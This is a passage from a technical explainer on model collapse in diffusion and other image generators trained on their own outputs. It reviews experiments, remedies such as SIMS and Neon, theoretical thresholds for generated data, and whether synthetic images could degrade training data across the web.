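A control run with only real faces showed no decline, so retraining alone did not cause the collapse. Bohacek and Farid also tested two possible causes in the run with no real faces. They matched the colours of the generated faces to those of real ones, because Stable Diffusion's pictures had too much contrast and saturation. In a separate test, they replaced the worst pictures with better ones. Neither change slowed the collapse.

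Retraining the damaged 25% model on real faces for five more rounds brought FID back to its original level, but some faces remained distorted. How well the pictures matched their captions also varied more than in the original model. FID therefore does not always reflect damage visible in individual pictures.

This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Bertrand and colleagues' loops were stable with a far larger share of generated images, and if each model added a fixed mistake, a 3.3% share would hardly matter. Strong guidance may have contributed, since Yoon and colleagues found that it ruins Stable Diffusion's pictures over repeated fine-tuning, and so may the very small training set. But nobody has shown which difference is responsible, and one experiment with 900 faces is weak evidence about models that train on billions of images. It is still a good reason not to treat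 any particular share of real images as safe.

Better filtering may also help. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that generated images gradually lose the orderly structure that real images have in a network's internal features. The team used this difference to remove the less realistic generated images from mixed training sets, which reduced collapse on several datasets without increasing the computation needed for training.

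### Generated images as a negative example

Another approach is to train on generated images in order to learn what to avoid. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, introduced a method called SIMS, which has four steps:

1. Train a base diffusion model as usual.
2. Generate a set of pictures with it.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on those pictures alone, which makes the copy worse.
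4. When generating new pictures, steer away from the copy.

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable. If $u_{\text{base}}$ and $u_{\text{copy}}$ are the two models' estimates, SIMS uses

$$u_{\text{SIMS}} = u_{\text{base}} - \omega\,(u_{\text{copy}} - u_{\text{base}}),$$

where *ω* sets the strength of the correction. The difference in brackets shows how training on its own pictures changes the model, and the minus sign reverses that change. Running two networks doubles the work of generating each picture.

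On ImageNet images at 512 × 512 pixels, the base model had an FID of 2.56. Fine-tuning the model on 1.5 million of its own images raised FID to 6.07, but using the same images in SIMS lowered FID to 1.73.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether SIMS works in a loop by running it for 100 generations on points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, using a small diffusion model. Every generation trained on the same 1,000 real points plus generated ones. The table gives the distance from the true distribution once the loop had settled, as a multiple of the distance in generation 1.

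| Generated points per generation | Ordinary training | SIMS, best *ω* |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.013 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.078 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.204 |

SIMS almost entirely prevented the damage with up to about 250 generated points, and greatly reduced it with more. Under ordinary training, the damage levelled off, as the theory of stable loops predicts, but at a much higher level than sampling error alone would cause. Fitting only a mean and covariance to the same data would raise the squared error by at most about 50%, so most of the damage must come from the diffusion network and the way it generates samples.

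The tests on images covered only a second generation. SIMS prevented any decline with up to 30,000 generated images added to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10, and up to 15,000 added to the 70,000 faces in FFHQ. Within those limits, the generated images slightly improved the result, for unknown reasons. Alemohammad and colleagues reported the best result over several settings of *ω* and training length, so a developer who can't try as many may get worse results.

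Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, simplified the idea by applying the correction to the network's weights. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\text{copy}}$ the weights after brief fine-tuning on the model's own pictures, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = (1+\omega)\,\theta_{\text{base}} - \omega\,\theta_{\text{copy}}.$$

The method produces a single network, so generating a picture takes no extra work. It also applies to generators other than diffusion models. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, it lowered the FID of xAR-L from 1.28 to 1.02 with 0.36% more training compute, and 1,000 generated pictures were enough to reach 1.05.

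Neon works because most generators favour typical pictures. Fine-tuning on those pictures makes the model favour them more, and reversing the change shifts it back towards unusual ones. Precision therefore falls as *ω* increases, while recall rises to a peak and then falls. If a generator favoured unusual pictures instead, the theory predicts that Neon would make it worse and ordinary training on its own output would help.

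Alemohammad and colleagues also tried Neon with artificially corrupted photographs instead of generated pictures, and FID did not improve. The method needs the particular biases of a generative model, but these biases do not have to come from the model being corrected. Pictures from two other kinds of generator also improved a diffusion model, though by less. These gains come from a single round of correction, and it is not yet clear whether they would last through a loop of many generations.

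## Adding new real images in every generation

A loop that reuses the same real images can stabilize, but later models learn nothing about the world beyond what those images contain. In a fresh data loop, each generation trains on newly drawn real images as well as generated ones, and image quality can hold steady or even keep improving. The result depends on the proportion of generated images and on whether they are a random sample of the previous model's output.

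### Where the loop settles

Alemohammad and colleagues ran this loop on two kinds of model. The first was a 100-dimensional Gaussian. They fitted generation 1 to either 100 or 1,000 real samples, and each later generation to 100 new real samples and 900 generated ones. The second was a diffusion model of MNIST digits. They trained generation 1 on either 2,000 or 3,000 real digits, and each later generation on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones. They measured the digits by FID and the Gaussian by the Wasserstein distance, which is the square root of the FID formula applied to the samples themselves. In both experiments, the distance levelled off within a few generations or a few dozen, and the final level did not depend on the first model.

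The first model's influence fades away because new data dilute its errors. In the Gaussian loop, 0.9 times the error in each generation's mean carries over to the next, so less than 2% of the original error is left after 40 generations.

To judge whether the generated samples helped, the team calculated an effective sample size, which is the number of real samples that would, alone, produce a model as good as the one the loop converges to. The generated samples help if this number is higher than the number of new real samples per generation, and do harm if it is lower.

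The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how they can help. The true variance is 1, and each generation now fits 100 new real samples plus 900 generated ones. At λ = 1, the expected squared error *V* of the mean settles where

$$V = 0.81\,V + \frac{0.1^2}{100} + \frac{0.9^2}{900} = 0.81\,V + 0.001,$$

so *V* is about 0.0053. The first term is the inherited error, and the other two are the sampling errors of the real and generated samples. A model fitted to 100 real samples alone has an error of 0.01, so the loop does better, with an effective sample size of about 190. The generated samples carry information from real samples that earlier generations used. When the 100 real samples stayed the same, the effective sample size was only 68.

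This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the loop discards real data from earlier generations. A developer who kept every real sample and ignored the generated ones would have 200 by generation 2, which is more than 190. For estimates of the mean, generated samples from the previous generation can at most double the effective sample size, however many there are. Alemohammad and colleagues found that drawing generated samples from many earlier generations raises it further, with diminishing returns.

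### The threshold for generated data

With a sampling bias of λ = 0.8, the variance instead settles at 100/(1000 − 720), or about 0.36, the same value as with fixed real data. It depends only on λ and the ratio of generated to real samples, so collecting ten times as much of both would not change it. The mean is more accurate than before, with a squared error of about 0.002. But by Wasserstein distance, the model is only about as good as one fitted to nine real samples.

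With fewer generated samples, the loss of variance can be small enough to be worth accepting. Suppose λ is still 0.8, each generation has *n* real samples, and *r*, the number of generated samples per real one, is small. The generated samples then reduce the squared Wasserstein distance by about 1.7*r*/*n*, because they lower the sampling error. But they also make the standard deviation too small by about 0.1*r*, which adds 0.01*r*². The two effects cancel when *r* is about 170/*n*, or about 170 generated samples in total. For smaller *n* the approximation is less good, and the full calculation gives lower numbers:

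| New real samples per generation | Generated samples that can be added without harm, λ = 0.8 | Ratio *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | about 140 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | about 170 | 0.017 |

With more real data, there is less sampling error for generated data to reduce, but the bias stays the same at any given ratio. Alemohammad and colleagues found this pattern in their 100-dimensional simulations, where the tolerable number of generated samples approached a limit as the real data grew. Stronger bias lowered the limit. At λ = 1, generated samples seemed to always help.

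"Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD" maps this threshold only for Gaussians and describes its extension to other models at λ = 1 as an open question. The paper's only image evidence is an MNIST experiment that used one ratio of real to generated images and no sampling bias. The experiment supports the claim that a fresh data loop can stabilize, but it doesn't show how many generated images a photograph generator could be trained on without degrading.

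### Unlabelled data that accumulate

People who collect images from the web usually keep the old ones and can't reliably tell which are real. Turgeman and Tirer analysed this case for a Gaussian model. The training pool starts with only real samples. Each generation adds a batch in which a fraction *s* (the synthetic fraction) comes from the current model and the rest is new real data. The next model fits the mean and covariance of the whole pool, weighting real and synthetic samples equally.

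They proved that the model converges to the true distribution if and only if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-s_t)\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}} = \infty,$$

where $n_t$ is the size of the new batch and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after it arrives. Each term is the share of the pool that consists of newly added real data. Any fixed real share above zero satisfies the condition, even 1%.

The error can still go to zero when the real share of each batch falls towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. With batches of equal size, the new batch makes up roughly 1/*t* of the pool, so the sum behaves like the sum of (1 − *s<sub>t</sub>*)/*t*. This sum is infinite, and the error goes to zero, if the real share shrinks like 1/ln *t*, which is about 11% at generation 10,000. A share that shrinks like 1/√*t*, which is 1% at that point, makes the sum finite and leaves some error permanently.

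However, convergence can be extremely slow. With a constant *s*, generation *t* multiplies the inherited error of the mean by about 1 − (1 − *s*)/*t*. Over many generations, the squared error inherited this way shrinks like $N^{-2(1-s)}$, where *N* is the size of the pool, while the squared error from sampling new data shrinks like 1/*N*. The overall rate is the slower of the two, which is 1/*N* when *s* is below 1/2 and $N^{-2(1-s)}$ when *s* is above 1/2.

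| Synthetic fraction *s* | Squared error of the mean shrinks like | Growth in data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1/*N* | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 1/*N*<sup>0.5</sup> | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 1/*N*<sup>0.2</sup> | 32 times |
| 0.99 | 1/*N*<sup>0.02</sup> | about 10<sup>15</sup> times |

At *s* = 1/2, the error shrinks like (ln *N*)/*N*. Below 1/2, generated data increase the error by a constant factor but do not change the rate at which it shrinks. At *s* = 0.99, the model converges in theory, but observing this would require more data than anyone could collect.

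A short experiment could end before a loop starts to recover and so show only decline. In a simulation that began with 20 real samples and added 10 per generation, the squared error first rose by 25% at *s* = 0.9 and by 62% at *s* = 0.99. Turgeman and Tirer proved a bound under which the rise could last until generation 10 at *s* = 0.9 and generation 100 at *s* = 0.99.

The same theory shows when it is worth detecting generated samples. Removing them all increases the effective sample size by at most a constant factor if they are a minority of each batch, but the benefit grows with the size of the pool if they are a majority. With a million samples and *s* between 0.9 and 0.95, perfect detection would make the data about a thousand times as valuable.

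### The test on photographs

Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10. The generation 1 model was trained on 5,000 photographs and had an FID of 33.8. Each later generation added 5,000 images to the training pool, which reached 45,000 in generation 9. For comparison, the last column gives the FID of a model trained only on the real photographs in the final pool.

| Synthetic fraction *s* | Real photographs in the final pool | Final FID | FID with those photographs alone |
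|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 0.25 | 35,000 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | 15,000 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Every loop that received new photographs improved on generation 1, as the theory predicts, but the improvement came from the photographs. Generated images made the final model worse in every case, and at *s* = 0.75 they roughly doubled its FID.

The theory predicts continued improvement at any *s* below 1, but at *s* = 0.75 FID stopped improving partway through. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training method or small model may be responsible. From generation 4 onward, they also trained each *s* = 0.75 model starting from the previous model's weights instead of from scratch. Each result comes from a single training run, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact values.

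The convergence proof also assumes unbiased samples. With biased sampling, the pool's variance would settle at (1 − *s*)/(1 − *s*λ), which is again 0.36 at *s* = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. Fresh data can therefore remove random errors over time without correcting a bias toward typical images, if every generation repeats that bias.

### Errors that diffusion models keep adding

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied how a diffusion network's learning mistakes build up when a fraction *s* of each training set is generated and the rest is fresh. They proved that, if the mistakes are small and diminish quickly enough over the generations, each mistake's contribution shrinks by a factor of *s*² per generation. At *s* = 0.9 this factor is 0.81, as in the Gaussian example. After ten generations, a mistake's contribution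 falls to 12% of its original size at *s* = 0.9 and to about a millionth at *s* = 0.5.

If every generation introduces an error of at least some fixed size, the model will repeatedly end up at least some fixed distance from the real distribution, even when it trains mostly on fresh real data. This could explain why a diffusion loop stops improving when a Gaussian loop would not, but nobody has tested whether it caused the CIFAR-10 result.

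The trace of noise that diffusion models leave in their pictures has a similar effect. Khelifa and colleagues calculated the loop's final distribution if this noise is the only source of error. It is a mixture of noisy copies of the real distribution. A fraction 1 − *s* of the mixture has gone through one round of noise, a fraction (1 − *s*)*s* has gone through two, and so on. The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 when half the data are fresh and 10 when a tenth are. More fresh data reduces the noise but can't remove it completely.

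Their remedy is to stop denoising a little later in each generation, so that the leftover noise shrinks towards zero. They proved that this removes the accumulated noise in the long run if the network makes no other errors. The instability that makes programs stop early limits how quickly a developer could move the stopping point. They simulated the remedy on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, so its value for images is still unknown.

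### Rare kinds of image

A loop can keep the right number of pictures in a rare category while losing the most typical ones. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained generators on small pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, 80% T-shirts or tops and 20% bags. Each training set had 72 fresh images and 56 generated ones. A classifier identified the bags and scored how clearly each looked like a bag. The team counted a bag as typical if it scored at least as high as the median real bag.

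After six rounds, the share of typical bags had fallen to 81.9% of their share among real images. When the team added noise to the compressed codes behind the generated pictures, the figure was 57.4%. The classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, because the noise had turned some pictures of tops into poor bags, which replaced the typical bags it had distorted.

More fresh data reduced the risk. With noise, typical bags ended below half their proper share in 35% of runs when 72 of the 128 images were real, compared with 8% when 112 were real. These training sets are very small, so chance plays a larger part than it would in a commercial model. But the experiment shows why a developer who checks only how often each category appears could miss a serious loss.

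### Could MAD poison the internet?

In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues described a "doomsday scenario" in which uncontrolled MAD poisons the quality and diversity of data across the whole internet. They thought unintended consequences in the near future seemed inevitable.

Their own simulations support a much milder prediction than a web whose images keep getting worse. They modelled the web as a Gaussian data source with a fixed share of real samples and varied the size of the training set. Without sampling bias, larger training sets always gave better models, but a smaller real share slowed the improvement. With 10% real data and sampling bias (λ between 0.9 and 0.97), improvement eventually almost stopped.

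The outcome depends on how many of the web's images are generated. There seem to be figures only for particular platforms, not for the whole web. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found AI imagery in about 25% of the top TikTok search results it examined in Spain, Germany and Poland, but in about 5% of those on Instagram. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classified 12% of the images in posts about a US election on X as AI-generated, and 10% of the people who shared images were responsible for 80% of the generated ones. Search results and election posts are not representative of the images that developers collect for training.

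A generated share of 25% among new training images would be well below the 50% at which Turgeman and Tirer's convergence rate changes. At that share and λ = 0.8, the Gaussian formula gives a final variance of 0.94, a modest loss compared with that at a 90% share, where the final variance is 0.36. A real image generator could lose more or less than this. The fully synthetic loop is a poor model of the web because existing photographs remain available and people keep taking new ones.

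Real-world training sets also differ from these loops by containing images from many models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, studied models that train on one another's output. They connected four image generators in several arrangements and fine-tuned them repeatedly on CIFAR-10. A larger fraction of synthetic data worsened FID in every arrangement.

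When the four models had different real data, training on one another's pictures generally made their outputs more alike. In the simplest theoretical case, each model trains on equal numbers of real and generated images, with the generated ones drawn equally from all the models. The variance between the models' average outputs then falls to at most a quarter of the variance between their real datasets. A web with many generators could therefore lose variety even if no model trained mainly on its own pictures.

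Human selection probably has a similar effect. When people post only their best pictures, many failures, such as distorted faces, stay out of later training sets. But a preference for conventional pictures would act as sampling bias.

A hidden watermark, added when an image is generated, could make it easier to filter out. But Alemohammad and colleagues warned that a self-consuming loop might amplify the watermark, as it did the cross-hatched pattern in the StyleGAN2 faces.

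So far, there is no sign that training on images from the web has made image generators worse. Turgeman and Tirer describe generative models as still improving dramatically. In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to tell real photographs from Midjourney pictures and were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This progress is strong evidence against the prediction of an imminent collapse in quality, but it doesn't prove that generated training data are harmless, because better architectures, captions and filtering could be hiding some harm.

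Variety is harder to judge, because Pavão chose the Midjourney pictures to be difficult, and a generator that could draw only a few kinds of convincing portrait might do just as well in such a test. To find out whether variety is shrinking, researchers would need to measure the recall of successive commercial models against the same broad set of photographs.
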